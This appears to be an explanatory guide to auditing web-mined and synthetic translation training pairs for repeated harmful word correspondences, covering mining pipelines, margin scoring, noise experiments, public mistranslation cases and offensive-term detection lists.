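# Auditing automatically mined training pairs for systematic harmful correspondences

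## What mined training pairs are and how they are made

Translation programs learn from pairs of sentences, most of which other programs collect from the web. Some of these pairs are wrong. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the English phrase "A map of the arrondissements of Paris" is paired with a sentence in Kikongo, a Central African language, that mentions Paris but does not translate the phrase. This mistake is harmless, since at worst it makes a model that learns from it slightly worse at translating phrases about maps.

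In an invented example of a harmful pair, the English sentence reads "Our neighbours are Muslims" and its supposed translation uses a slur instead of the ordinary word for Muslims. If several thousand other pairs in the collection contain the same swap, a model trained on the collection may produce the slur whenever somebody types the neutral word.

A *training pair* is an input and the output that a model should give for it, such as a sentence and its translation or an instruction and its answer. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns inputs into outputs. Training software feeds it an input, compares the result with the paired output, and slightly adjusts the numbers to make the paired output more probable. The software has no other standard of correctness, so a wrong pair makes the wrong output more probable.

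*Mining* means finding and matching pairs automatically. When the pairs are sentences in two languages, the resulting dataset is a *parallel corpus* or *bitext*. A *harmful correspondence* occurs when a neutral term is repeatedly paired in the data with an offensive or defamatory one that does not translate or answer it. The neutral terms of most concern are *identity terms*, which name a group of people, for example by religion, origin, sexual orientation or disability.

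People mine training pairs because translators are expensive. Language pairs like English–German often have millions of sentence pairs, while others have only thousands or fewer, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). Languages with little translated text therefore rely most on mining. Automatically aligned pairs made up 99.2% of the training data for African languages described in *Separating Grains from the Chaff* (2022). This material is also used outside translation systems. The training data of *Apertus* (2025), a general-purpose language model, includes two collections of sentence pairs.

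### From web pages to lists of numbers

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web that adds a snapshot of billions of pages each month. *CCAligned* (El-Kishky, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2019) started with 169 billion documents from 68 snapshots and kept one copy per web address, which left 29.6 billion. The alternative is to crawl chosen sites directly. *ParaCrawl* (Bañón, Chen and colleagues) used Common Crawl's statistics to pick sites with enough text in both languages, then downloaded them. It found 19,616 suitable web domains for German and 438 for Maltese, even though the threshold for Maltese was lower.

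Next, a small classifier predicts the language of each document from its character sequences, and other software splits the text into sentences. Neither step is trivial. For *CCMatrix*, Schwenk, Wenzek and colleagues (2019) had no splitting rules for some languages, so they used those of a related language (Spanish rules for Galician, for instance), or English rules if there was no related language. Schwenk, Chaudhary and colleagues (2019) dropped Thai from *WikiMatrix* because Thai does not mark the ends of sentences and they knew of no reliable free tool for splitting it. Both teams also checked the language of each sentence and removed exact duplicates.

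The pipeline then makes the sentences comparable across languages with an *encoder*, a model that turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers called its *embedding*. LASER, the encoder behind several of the best-known corpora, produces 1,024 numbers per sentence. Its developers trained it as half of a translation system, in which the encoder turned a sentence into an embedding and a decoder wrote the translation from that embedding. They discarded the decoder after training. Sentences with the same meaning tend to get similar embeddings, whatever their language, because the decoder needed the same information from each of them. LASER learned from older parallel text, including European Parliament proceedings, film subtitles and translations of the Quran, so these older pairs influence how a pipeline that uses LASER matches new ones.

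### Scoring a match

To find a translation for a sentence, the software looks up its nearest neighbours among the embeddings of the other language. The standard measure of nearness is *cosine similarity*, which depends on the angle between two embeddings $x$ and $y$:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Early systems kept every pair above a fixed cosine, but this lets in bad pairs because some sentences are close to almost every other sentence.

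Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, give a real example. The nearest English neighbour of a French sentence listing agricultural products (tea, rice, sugar and so on) is a sentence listing different crops, a wrong match with a cosine of 0.818. The nearest English neighbour of a second French sentence, about things one can safely ignore, is a correct translation, but the cosine is only 0.737, so no cosine threshold can keep the right pair and reject the wrong one.

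Their remedy was to divide the cosine by the average similarity of both sentences to their nearest neighbours. This *margin score* is

$$\text{margin}(x,y)=\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_k(x)+a_k(y)\right)}$$

Here $a_k(x)$ is the average cosine between $x$ and the $k$ sentences of the other language that lie closest to it, and $a_k(y)$ is the same average for $y$. The four nearest neighbours of the crop sentence have cosines of 0.818, 0.817, 0.814 and 0.808, which average 0.814. For the other sentence they are 0.737, 0.499, 0.498 and 0.488, averaging 0.556. Using only the French sentences' neighbours, to keep the arithmetic short:

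- wrong pair: 0.818 / 0.814 ≈ 1.00
- right pair: 0.737 / 0.556 ≈ 1.33

The order has reversed, and any threshold between the two values now works. On a standard English–German mining test, switching from cosine to margin raised the F1 score (which combines the share of extracted pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that are extracted) from 77.0 to 94.8 under the simplest search strategy. Even so, about one extracted pair in twenty was wrong according to the test's answer key.

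The crop example should worry an auditor for another reason. The two sentences matched because they have the same shape and subject and differ in the particular nouns. Sentences about two different groups of people can resemble each other in just this way, as can a neutral sentence and a hostile one about the same group. The margin helps only if the crowd of near-misses is there to pull the score down. (Embedding scores have other biases too, which matter more when they serve as filters.)

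The margin is also why duplicates and stray languages matter. If a German collection contains English or Hungarian copies of the sentence being matched, those copies become very close neighbours, and the correct German translation no longer stands out. The same problem affects common sentences in a very large crawl, where one sentence may have many valid translations. For CCMatrix, Schwenk and colleagues raised $k$ from 4 to 16 so that these translations would not keep each other from standing out. Exact deduplication removes only identical sentences, so if a site uses the same slur in ten thousand differently worded sentences, all of them remain.

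To choose a threshold for WikiMatrix, Schwenk and colleagues mined at several settings, trained translation systems on each result, and compared their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation. Scores rose as looser thresholds let in more data, then fell as the extra pairs got noisier. They chose 1.04 but released everything down to 1.02 so that users could set their own threshold, warning that they did not expect many pairs that low to be good translations. CCMatrix used 1.06 after a similar test on Hungarian–Danish. This method is sensible for tuning average quality but close to useless for detecting harmful correspondences, because a BLEU score over a whole test set would hardly move if a system translated the word for one minority as an insult.

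### Matching within pages or across the whole crawl

The corpora differ most in which sentences the software may compare at all.

| Corpus | Text searched | Candidates for each sentence | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 68 Common Crawl snapshots | Sentences on the matching page | Over 1 billion pairs with English |
| ParaCrawl, release 5 | About 150,000 web domains | Sentences on the matching page | 223 million pairs with English |
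| WikiMatrix | Wikipedia, 595 million sentences | All sentences in the other language | 135 million pairs |
| CCMatrix, first version | 10 Common Crawl snapshots, 32.7 billion sentences | All sentences in the other language | 4.5 billion pairs |

CCAligned first pairs whole pages by their web addresses. It treats two pages as translations of each other if their addresses become identical once language codes such as "en-gb" and "zh-cn" are removed, and if the codes agree with the language of the text. LASER and the margin score then match sentences within each pair of pages. El-Kishky and colleagues had human judges check 180 of the page pairs and reported a precision of 94.5%, after a second round of judging for pages that had changed since the crawl or were only partly translated. The sentence pairs did much worse when Kreutzer and colleagues read samples of them.

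ParaCrawl matches pages by content. A translation system translates every page of a site into the other language, and the software compares the vocabulary of the result with the site's existing pages, giving rare words more weight. An alignment tool then pairs the sentences, and a classifier called Bicleaner discards pairs that score below 0.7. Bañón and colleagues deliberately collected too much and relied on the classifier to filter it. The German–English corpus shrank from 5.04 billion raw pairs to 36.9 million clean ones, a reduction of more than 99%. The team also released the raw version.

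WikiMatrix and CCMatrix compare sentences directly, without matching pages first. Every sentence in one language is a candidate for every sentence in the other, which for Japanese and Russian in CCMatrix means about $8.7\times10^{18}$ comparisons. The earlier WikiMatrix procedure would have needed over six months for that on a machine with eight graphics processors. Schwenk and colleagues made it feasible by splitting up the work and heavily compressing the embeddings. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), which builds on CCMatrix, notes that the search is approximate. Comparing sentences directly finds translations even on pages that no address or link connects. The WikiMatrix team acknowledged that it might also increase the risk of misalignment, and left a proper comparison of the two approaches for later.

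For an auditor, the main advantage of page matching is that pairs can be traced to their source. A bad pair from CCAligned or ParaCrawl points to a particular site, where a person or translation software may have introduced the offensive word, and removing the site may remove the problem. A bad pair from CCMatrix may join two sentences that were written independently. In that case, each sentence can make sense on its own page, and the harmful correspondence exists only because the encoder gave the two sentences similar embeddings.

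### What pipelines do in 2026

Newer pipelines keep the same basic method but update its components. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) propose separating two questions that older pipelines combined: whether two sentences have the same content, and whether one is a good translation of the other. To answer the first, they use cosine similarity from newer encoders, choosing an encoder and threshold for each translation direction. They tested four encoders on 6,654 directions, and the best encoder overall ranked first in fewer than half of the directions. Choosing by direction therefore seems right, but it does not replace the margin. Both of Artetxe and Schwenk's examples run from French to English, so a threshold for that direction would have failed on them as the global one did. Newer encoders may space sentences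 more evenly, but this needs checking for each direction.

Other teams have moved to new sources. *Enhancing Scientific Discourse* (2026) describes 11.7 million pairs from the titles and abstracts of theses in 62 academic repositories. In *Mobilizing the Archive*, Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos (2026) mine scanned grammars and dictionaries for languages with almost no web presence. Text-recognition software reads each page, then a model that handles both images and text uses the layout, such as parallel columns or a translation printed under each line, to pick out example sentences and their translations. Finally, rules remove pairs with very unequal lengths, near-copies and text in the wrong language. This yielded an average of 2,578 pairs per language across 20 languages, from 137 for Dogri to 14,263 for Iloko.

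The language rule in that pipeline requires a classifier to recognize the better-known language, but the rare-language text only has to be classified as something else, presumably because many of these languages aren't covered by any classifier. The rule therefore can't confirm that the text is in the right rare language. Some old grammars may also name a people by a word that its members now reject, and nothing in the cleaning rules would catch it. With only a couple of thousand pairs per language, a few such examples could be most of what a model learns about that people's name.

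### Pairs that models write

Mining finds both halves of a pair, while other methods have a model write one or both. In *back-translation*, a model translates ordinary text from one language into another, and the next model trains on the resulting pairs. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project to translate between some 200 languages, combined public, mined and back-translated pairs, and warned that the mined and back-translated ones are typically much noisier than human translation.

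*Synthetic instruction pairs* teach a model to follow requests. A developer typically gives a model some sample instructions, asks for many more like them, has the same or another model answer each one, and automatically discards repeats and malformed answers. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer runs a large set of inputs through the teacher and uses the outputs as the student's targets. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run, and may pick up traits of the teacher that a person reading the data could not see. The two categories overlap, since training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to synthetic instructions is also distillation.

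Pairs mined from a crawl mix the errors of many writers and translators, but a single model generating pairs can repeat the same wrong word for a group in every document that mentions the group.

In all three kinds of data, nobody has read most of the pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers for their audit, who read 8,037 of the 907 million CCAligned pairs that have English on one side, or about one in 113,000. Machine-made corpora are read no more closely. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, used translation models to put 155 million English documents into 36 languages. To choose the models, they had one native speaker in each of seven languages rate translations of the same ten documents. They present the ratings as a way to select models and do not claim that they validate the corpus. Ibrahim and colleagues call manual inspection infeasible at such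 scales. That is true of reading every pair, but reading a well-chosen sample still takes little effort.

The auditor therefore has to decide where to look. The first step is to work out how a repeated error becomes a stable fault in the model. The auditor then chooses identity terms and a slur detector, reads samples, and searches the full corpus for lopsided word pairings. Next, the auditor tests the trained model and tries to trace its errors to particular pairs and their recorded origins, and only then filters the data and repairs the model. Synthetic and distilled pairs come last because they require changes to several of these steps.

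## How repeated bad pairs become a stable wrong mapping

A translation model does not store one fixed translation for each word. For every input $x$ it assigns a probability to each possible output $y$, written $p(y\mid x)$, and training adjusts these probabilities to fit the pairs. The usual measure of misfit is *cross-entropy*, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the paired outputs:

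$$L=-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Suppose one input occurs in $N$ pairs, and $n_y$ of those pairs have the output $y$. Together they add $-\sum_y n_y\log p(y\mid x)$ to the total. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, raising one means lowering others, and the sum is smallest when

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{n_y}{N}$$

A perfectly fitted model therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data, including those of wrong outputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that even a model trained on error-free text should make certain errors, because training fits it to a distribution rather than a list of facts.

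### Fifty pairs

Take an invented rare term for a group of people that occurs in 50 pairs.

| Output | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good translation A | 12 | 24% |
| Good translation B | 8 | 16% |
| The slur | 15 | 30% |
| Fifteen different errors | 1 each | 2% each |

Good translations outnumber the slur 20 to 15, but they are split between two wordings, so the slur is the most likely single output. Translation systems usually search for the most probable output, so this one would produce the slur every time, even though fewer than a third of the pairs contain it. A system that picks outputs at random in proportion to their probabilities would produce it about three times in ten.

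If the 15 slur pairs were replaced with 15 more errors, all different, 30 of the 50 pairs would still be wrong, but no single error would make up more than 2% of the pairs, and translation A would win with 24%. *Systematic errors*, which repeat in the same direction, therefore matter much more than random ones.

Deleting four of the original slur pairs leaves 11, against 12 for translation A, which is enough to change the top output. But a system that draws at random would still produce the slur about 24% of the time.

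The search method can also determine whether a model outputs the slur, because models generate text in small pieces, often parts of words. If both good translations begin with the same piece, that piece has a probability of 40%. A system that takes the most probable piece at each step (*greedy decoding*) would choose it and end up at translation A. A system that compares several longer candidates (*beam search*) could choose the slur instead, because its probability of 30% is higher than A's 24%.

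Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this vote-splitting directly by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. In one experiment, the wrong solutions followed either one false rule or two. Adding the second rule left the correct solutions' share of the probability almost the same (47.9% against 47.8%), but raised the share of head-to-head comparisons they won against a wrong solution from 47% to 79%. Krestnikov first interpreted this increase as evidence that models filter out errors that are hard to compress, but has since withdrawn that interpretation.

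### What the rest of the sentence changes

The input $x$ is the whole sentence, and most sentences occur only once. A model can still handle new sentences because what it learns from one sentence carries over to similar ones. The 50 pairs therefore have unequal influence on the output for a new sentence, and the pairs most similar to it have the most.

Suppose 20 of the 50 sentences are complaints, and 12 of the 15 slur pairs are among them. The slur is then the output for 60% of the complaints (12 of 20) but 10% of the other sentences (3 of 30). It appears in the output for a remark about someone being late, but not for a birthday greeting.

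Another of Krestnikov's experiments supports this. Errors that a model could predict from the context did more damage than errors it could not. The experiment measured the correct answer's share of the probability that the model, which had 474 million parameters, assigned to the correct answer and all the possible wrong ones. That share was 54.9% when each wrong answer in the training data was chosen at random from the possible ones, but 43.4% when a visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. The correct answer still had more probability than the particular wrong answer in the data, so the model had not simply switched to the false system.

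A test set can also miss a wrong mapping that appears only in certain contexts. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, added German–French pairs to a German–English corpus until half the target sentences were French, yet only 6.7% of the system's outputs on the test set were in French. They attribute this to the test sentences being closer in subject matter to the clean data than to the added French data. By the same logic, a test set of formal news may contain no sentences of the kind in which a slur is the most likely translation.

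### Where the repetition comes from

Random mismatches between sentences produce scattered errors. For a harmful correspondence, something has to make the same mistake happen again and again.

One candidate is text that is offensive on one side only. *No Language Left Behind* counted the training pairs in which only one side contained terms from its lists of offensive words. Mined data had less of this potential toxicity than two subtitle collections, OpenSubtitles (films and television) and QED (educational videos). In a sample of the flagged material, the team found that "a great proportion were misaligned bitext". By far the most common fault was complete omission, where one side had no counterpart to the offensive content. Less often, the translation had toned it down. The team gave no count, so the finding does not establish how often these faults occur.

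Omission alone does not create a harmful correspondence. If a subtitler drops the same swear word from a hundred different lines, a model trained to translate the originals into the subtitles learns to leave it out. Developers often also train on the same pairs in reverse, which gives the model a hundred harmless lines whose "translations" contain a swear word. The model may learn to swear occasionally without tying the word to any group, but the risk that it will form such a tie grows when the harmless lines repeatedly name the same group.

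The *No Language Left Behind* team warned that training on such pairs can encourage added toxicity, meaning offensive content in an output with no counterpart in the input. This is plausible, but *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022), which measured added toxicity in translations into 164 languages, left to future work whether it rises with the amount of toxicity in the training data.

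Two sentences can also match correctly when the writer of one uses a slur as the ordinary word for a group. Every such pair from that writer, website or old dictionary makes the same wrong output more likely. This is probably the hardest source to catch by checking alignment, because the rest of the sentence is a good translation. Translation software that has already learned the slur can also spread it to many more web pages.

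Spam and pornography cause trouble because there is so much of both. *No Language Left Behind* normally treats toxicity as a problem only when a translation adds it, but it makes an exception for back-translated text because web crawls contain so much pornographic and toxic material. Spam sites also reuse sentences, and if the matching software mismatches them, it can pair one obscene line with many harmless ones.

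Duplicates make all these faults worse, because the training software treats one bad pair copied onto a thousand pages as if a thousand translators had independently made the same mistake.

Finally, pairs mined from parallel news can swap names. Rival politicians, or two peoples in a conflict, appear in the same articles and often in neighbouring sentences. An alignment tool that is off by one sentence will pair one name with the other, and because the names keep appearing together, the same swap can recur across many articles. Swapping the attackers and the victims in a report would be defamatory even without a slur.

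### What the noise experiments found

Khayrallah and Koehn ran an early controlled test of which errors matter. They started with a clean German–English corpus of about 83 million words and word-like units per language, then added one type of artificial noise at a time, in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data's size. Their systems used recurrent networks, an older design than today's models. The system trained only on clean data scored 27.2 BLEU.

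- Shuffled pairs, in which the English sentence had nothing to do with the German one, cost only 0.7 points when added at 5% and 1.9 points at 100%.
- Untranslated pairs, in which the "English" side was a copy of the German, cut the score to 17.6 at 5% and to 3.2 at 100%. At 20%, the system returned 60% of the test sentences as exact copies of the input.

Shuffling scatters the errors, while copying follows one simple rule that works for every sentence. Even so, copying does more damage than its frequency suggests. At the 5% level, copies make up only about one pair in 21, so a model that matched frequencies would copy with a probability of just under 5%. The likely explanation is that a long sentence has one exact copy but a huge number of acceptable translations. If the other 95% is spread over thousands of translations, the copy may still be more probable than any one of them. Khayrallah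 and Koehn suggest that their system overfitted the copied data, which could also have contributed.

In a hand-sorted sample of 200 pairs from an early, raw version of ParaCrawl, 41% were misaligned, 4% were untranslated, and only 23% were acceptable. Adding an equal amount of this raw data to the clean data cut the score to 17.3. Judging by the controlled tests, the few untranslated pairs probably did more damage than the many misaligned ones.

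In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added 21,000 wrong pairs, about 12% of the total, to 160,000 German–English pairs, varying only which side repeated. They tested each resulting model on an ordinary test set and 21 probe sentences for *hallucinations*, outputs that depend mostly on what the model has already written and little on the input.

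| Wrong pairs added | BLEU on the ordinary test | Result on the 21 probe sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different inputs, each with a different output | 33.75 | 7 hallucinations |
| 21 inputs, each with 1,000 different outputs | 34.03 | 16 outputs stuck in repeated phrases |
| 21 outputs, each with 1,000 different inputs | 33.26 | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training output |
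| 21 pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | 33.89 | All 21 wrong outputs memorised |

The last row should worry an auditor most. The model reproduced the wrong outputs perfectly and could no longer translate those 21 inputs correctly, scoring 0.39 BLEU against correct translations, compared with 20.59 for the clean model. Yet it scored slightly higher than the clean model on the ordinary test set, so a developer who looked only at that score would have released it.

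The model that saw each wrong output with 1,000 different inputs comes closest to the spam problem. It answered eight of the 21 probe inputs with a memorised line, although it had seen none of them in training. From English to German, this happened only twice. With 21 probe sentences and a small model, the exact rates mean little, but the link between the pattern of repetition and the type of failure is useful for diagnosis.

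Raunak and colleagues also found that small changes to the input of a memorised pair can easily cause hallucinations. They trained ten models on different random parts of the data and picked the 100 pairs whose translations depended most on whether the model had trained on that pair. Inserting a common word at the start of the input caused hallucinations for 51 of them, compared with one of 100 random pairs.

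#### Newer tests on language models

Later work on general language models mostly confirms that scattered noise does little harm to average scores. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on web text mixed with random tokens (word pieces). Even when a fifth of the dataset was random, prediction loss on clean text rose by only about 1%.

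In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) filtered poor pairs out of the real translations used to train a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Their filter was a quality-estimation model, which scores translations without a human reference. It discarded about a quarter of the Chinese–English pairs and 71% of the Indonesian–English ones. With five example translations in the prompt, the model trained on filtered data did slightly worse than the unfiltered one in all four directions. Without examples, the only large change was from English to Chinese, where filtering raised BLEU from 9.6 to 24.2. Qorib and colleagues conclude that models at this scale are "quite resilient to noisy data", but this conclusion concerns average scores, each from a single training run.

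*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) allows a rough comparison between scattered and concentrated errors. When the experimenters replaced 40% of the reference translations with unrelated sentences, the score of Qwen2, a small language model, fell from 44.8 to 42.7 BLEU. When they flipped 40% of the labels in a task with two possible answers, where each question had only one possible wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7%. Llama-2, a larger model, showed a weaker version of the same pattern, falling from 52.0 to 50.4 BLEU and from 94.1% to 85.1% accuracy. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tasks differ in much more than how their errors are spread, and Llama-2 oddly did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none.

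Krestnikov's main experiment is closer to a clean test because it holds the task and the amount of error fixed. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The largest of the main models (86 million parameters) answered 52.8% of new problems correctly when the wrong solutions contained random errors, compared with 35.5% when they followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave it the higher probability in 72% of comparisons. This rose to 90% when 80% of the solutions followed it.

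The result also held outside mathematics, in Wikipedia paragraphs where Krestnikov applied a fixed swap of names (every "France" became "Japan", for instance) to half the training text. The models favoured the true paragraph in only 46–49% of comparisons, no better than chance. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a harmful correspondence because it replaces names consistently. The one exception among the mathematical tests was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication, which lost some probability to the correct answer. Consistency therefore does not guarantee that a model will give an error as much probability as the correct answer, and nobody yet knows which properties of a false rule decide this.

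*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) is much less optimistic about noise in general, reporting that performance and safety dropped sharply when just 10% of the data used to fine-tune GPT-4o, a large commercial model, was incorrect. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since plausible wrong answers probably have more in common with each other than random tokens do. Either way, treating 10% as a safe level of error would be unwise.

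### Three public cases

In October 2008, users of Microsoft's translator noticed that, when translating from English to German, it replaced the name of a US election candidate with the name of someone from the other party. In Microsoft's *Politically Incorrect Machines* (2008), Vikram Dendi of the translator team blamed misaligned sentences combined with rare names. A name may occur only a few times among millions of sentences, so a few bad alignments can decide its translation. The translator was an older statistical system based on how often words occurred together, but the small-numbers problem is the same as in the 50-pair example. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which the company named a cause in the data. Microsoft did not publish the sentences, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

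In 2017, WeChat translated *hei laowai*, a neutral Chinese phrase for a Black foreigner, as the N-word. Ann James, a Black American living in Shanghai, had told her colleagues that she was running late, and the slur appeared in the app's translation of a reply. *WeChat translates 'black foreigner' into racial slur* (BBC, 2017) reports that the local outlet That's Shanghai tested thephrase in other sentences. The app translated it neutrally in a birthday wish but produced the slur when the sentence contained words like "late" or "lazy".

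We would expect this if the slur had been common in hostile training sentences. But WeChat only apologised, blamed its algorithms and said it had fixed the problem, so the cause in the training data remains an inference from the outputs. Gizmodo reported that Microsoft's translators gave neutral results even with negative words, which suggests that the fault was specific to one system.

In 2023, Instagram's automatic translation inserted the word "terrorist" into some Palestinian users' biographies. Martin's *Instagram Egregiously Mistranslates Palestinian User Bios* describes the trigger as a combination of the English word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag emoji and an Arabic phrase meaning "thank God". Instagram's owner, Meta, apologised and said it had fixed the problem, but did not explain it. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology,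 suggested that the model had learned the association from prejudiced text online. They had no access to the training data, so this too is an inference. If they are right, the association could have come from ordinary text in one language rather than from translation pairs, and an auditor who searched only the parallel corpus might find nothing.

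## Choosing the terms to check and a detector for slurs

To search a corpus for cases like these, an auditor needs a list of identity terms that may appear in an input and a list of offensive terms that should not appear in the output paired with it. Because training often runs in both directions, the auditor usually needs both lists in each language.

### Identity terms for the input side

HolisticBias, a set of English test sentences about people, is a reasonable starting point because it uses nearly 600 descriptors in 13 categories, such as religion, disability and sexual orientation. It reflects American English, so speakers of other languages have to add the groups that people insult in those languages.

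The list then needs every form of each term, because matching software usually looks for exact words. For English, it needs *Muslim*, *Muslims* and the older spelling *Moslem*. For German, it needs *Muslim*, *Muslims*, *Muslime*, *Muslimen*, *Muslimin* and *Musliminnen*, their older spellings, and the adjective with its endings. It also needs variant spellings of names, such as *Sámi*, *Sami* and *Saami* for the same people. An older name used by outsiders, which many Sámi reject, belongs on the offensive list.

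It is easy to forget that a language may be written in more than one script. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran a list of offensive words on test sentences in eleven languages. The list flagged nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari and the sentences were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is.

The input list should also include the words that members of a group use for themselves. For queer slang in English, one source is *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset that community members checked.

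### Offensive terms for the output side

The output list needs slurs above all, but also accusations such as "terrorist", which Instagram added to Palestinian users' biographies. A list of swear words will probably not include "terrorist", which is an ordinary word in news reports. The auditor should mark such entries and count them only when nothing in the input corresponds to them.

Native speakers have to decide what goes on this list, because two words can name the same people while one is much more offensive than the other. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that a translation system sometimes rendered "queer" as a Spanish or Catalan word with a related meaning but a very different level of offensiveness. A bilingual dictionary might well give the two as equivalents. Region also matters. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system that rewrites offensive sentences politely.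 The team read 150 of its results in each of fifteen languages and found that it missed local curse words, including a South American Spanish expression that a reader in Madrid might not recognise. The team also had trouble with words like "idiot", which are rude in some settings and almost friendly in others.

Some words are offensive only in some contexts. In many languages, names of animals and body parts are also used as insults, so a list that includes them will flag biology articles. Native speakers can often replace such a word on the list with a short phrase that is nearly always offensive.

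Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group now use among themselves, are harder because even group members disagree about them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) collected judgements from 21 people in Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, using 100 posts for each of three English slurs. Their agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on whether to report a post was similarly low (0.15) when the annotators assumed that its author was an outsider. The annotators had no training and came from AI research networks, so the exact figures may not apply to other readers, but relying on one native speaker per language looks unwise.

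An auditor only has to decide whether a word is an acceptable translation of a neutral term, which is easier than what a moderator has to decide. A translation program does not belong to the group that reclaimed a slur, so the slur should stay on the output list. The auditor can excuse it where the input contains its counterpart.

### The ready-made lists for 200 languages

Few auditors can commission all this for every language, so many will start from the lists that *No Language Left Behind* published for 200 languages.

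The team wrote an English list and had professionals translate it. A form gave each entry's category, part of speech, register and dictionary sense, with space for inflected forms and a second translator's review. Translators could also add around forty local terms with no direct English equivalent. The median list has 143 entries, the shortest 36 and the longest 6,078. Length is a poor guide to coverage. The Czech list, for example, has 2,534 entries largely because Czech words have so many forms.

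These lists mix hate speech with profanity, insults, pornographic terms and body parts, so only some of those 143 entries are slurs. The team thought that ethnic and racial slurs might be the hardest terms to translate. The original list was mostly American English, so a slur for a minority in Ethiopia would probably appear only if it was among the forty additions. Before using a list, an auditor should ask speakers of the language to check that it covers slurs for the groups in the audit.

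The software converts everything to lowercase and looks for each entry with a space or the end of the line on either side, so it does not find "ass" inside "bass". It counts each distinct entry once per sentence. Because of the lowercasing, it can't distinguish the name Dick from the vulgar word.

The method breaks down when spaces do not separate words. For Chinese, Burmese, Korean and two Indian languages, Costa-jussà and colleagues ran both the sentences and the lists through SentencePiece, a tool that cuts text into frequent character sequences. But the tool may cut a word differently inside a sentence than on its own, and then the two no longer match. They dropped 27 languages from the study because even SentencePiece did not separate words reliably. These included Thai, Khmer and Lao, as well as Hindi and Bengali, which do use spaces. For those last two, the likely cause is software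 that treats vowel signs as punctuation and splits words at them. The study also dropped Igbo and Pangasinan because too many entries on their lists were offensive only in context.

### How often the lists are right

The *No Language Left Behind* team tested its lists on Jigsaw, a collection of English Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. About 13.8% of the test comments were toxic. *Precision* is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and *recall* is the share of toxic comments that the lists flag.

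| Language | Listed items needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | One or more | 62.8% | 71.4% |
| English | Two or more | 88.1% | 19.7% |
| French | One or more | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| Mean over the other languages tested | One or more | 56.0% | 22.8% |
| Mean over the other languages tested | Two or more | 76.0% | 3.2% |

The team had no labelled comments in most languages, so it translated the English ones with its own model and averaged the results for languages with a chrF++ score above 45. Machine translation can soften or drop an insult, so the lists may not be the only reason for the 22.8%. Still, a low count in one of these languages is very weak evidence that a corpus is clean.

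Precision also depends on how common toxic text is. When only one hit was required, the English list flagged 6.6% of harmless comments. Suppose an auditor runs it on a million sentences, of which 1,000 are toxic. It would flag about 714 of those and some 66,000 harmless sentences, so only about 1% of the flagged sentences would be toxic. Requiring two hits would raise this to about 5%, but would find only 197 of the toxic sentences.

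Costa-jussà and colleagues saw this effect in practice. Native speakers read every translation that the lists had flagged, first from HolisticBias, which often triggers offensive output, and then from FLORES-200, a set of formal sentences that rarely does.

| Language | False alarms, HolisticBias | Share of hits | False alarms, FLORES-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 0 of 158 | 0% | 1 of 1 |
| Spanish | 0 of 1,827 | 0% | No hits |
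| French | 1 of 898 | 0.1% | No hits |
| Basque | 45 of 4,802 | 0.9% | 2 of 2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 313 of 5,264 | 5.9% | 19 of 23 |
| Western Persian | 427 of 1,192 | 35.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 29 of 49 | 59.2% | 1 of 2 |

On the formal sentences, 32 of the 37 hits were false. A mined corpus probably lies between the two, so an auditor can't assume either error rate applies to it.

The readers also checked 255 to 280 unflagged HolisticBias translations per language. They found no misses in five languages, and the highest miss rate was 2.9%, in French. But they were told to count a miss only if the offensive word was an inflected form of a word already on the list. If a list lacked a slur altogether, every sentence containing that slur counted as correctly unflagged. The low rates therefore show only that the lists include most plurals and verb endings of the words they cover.

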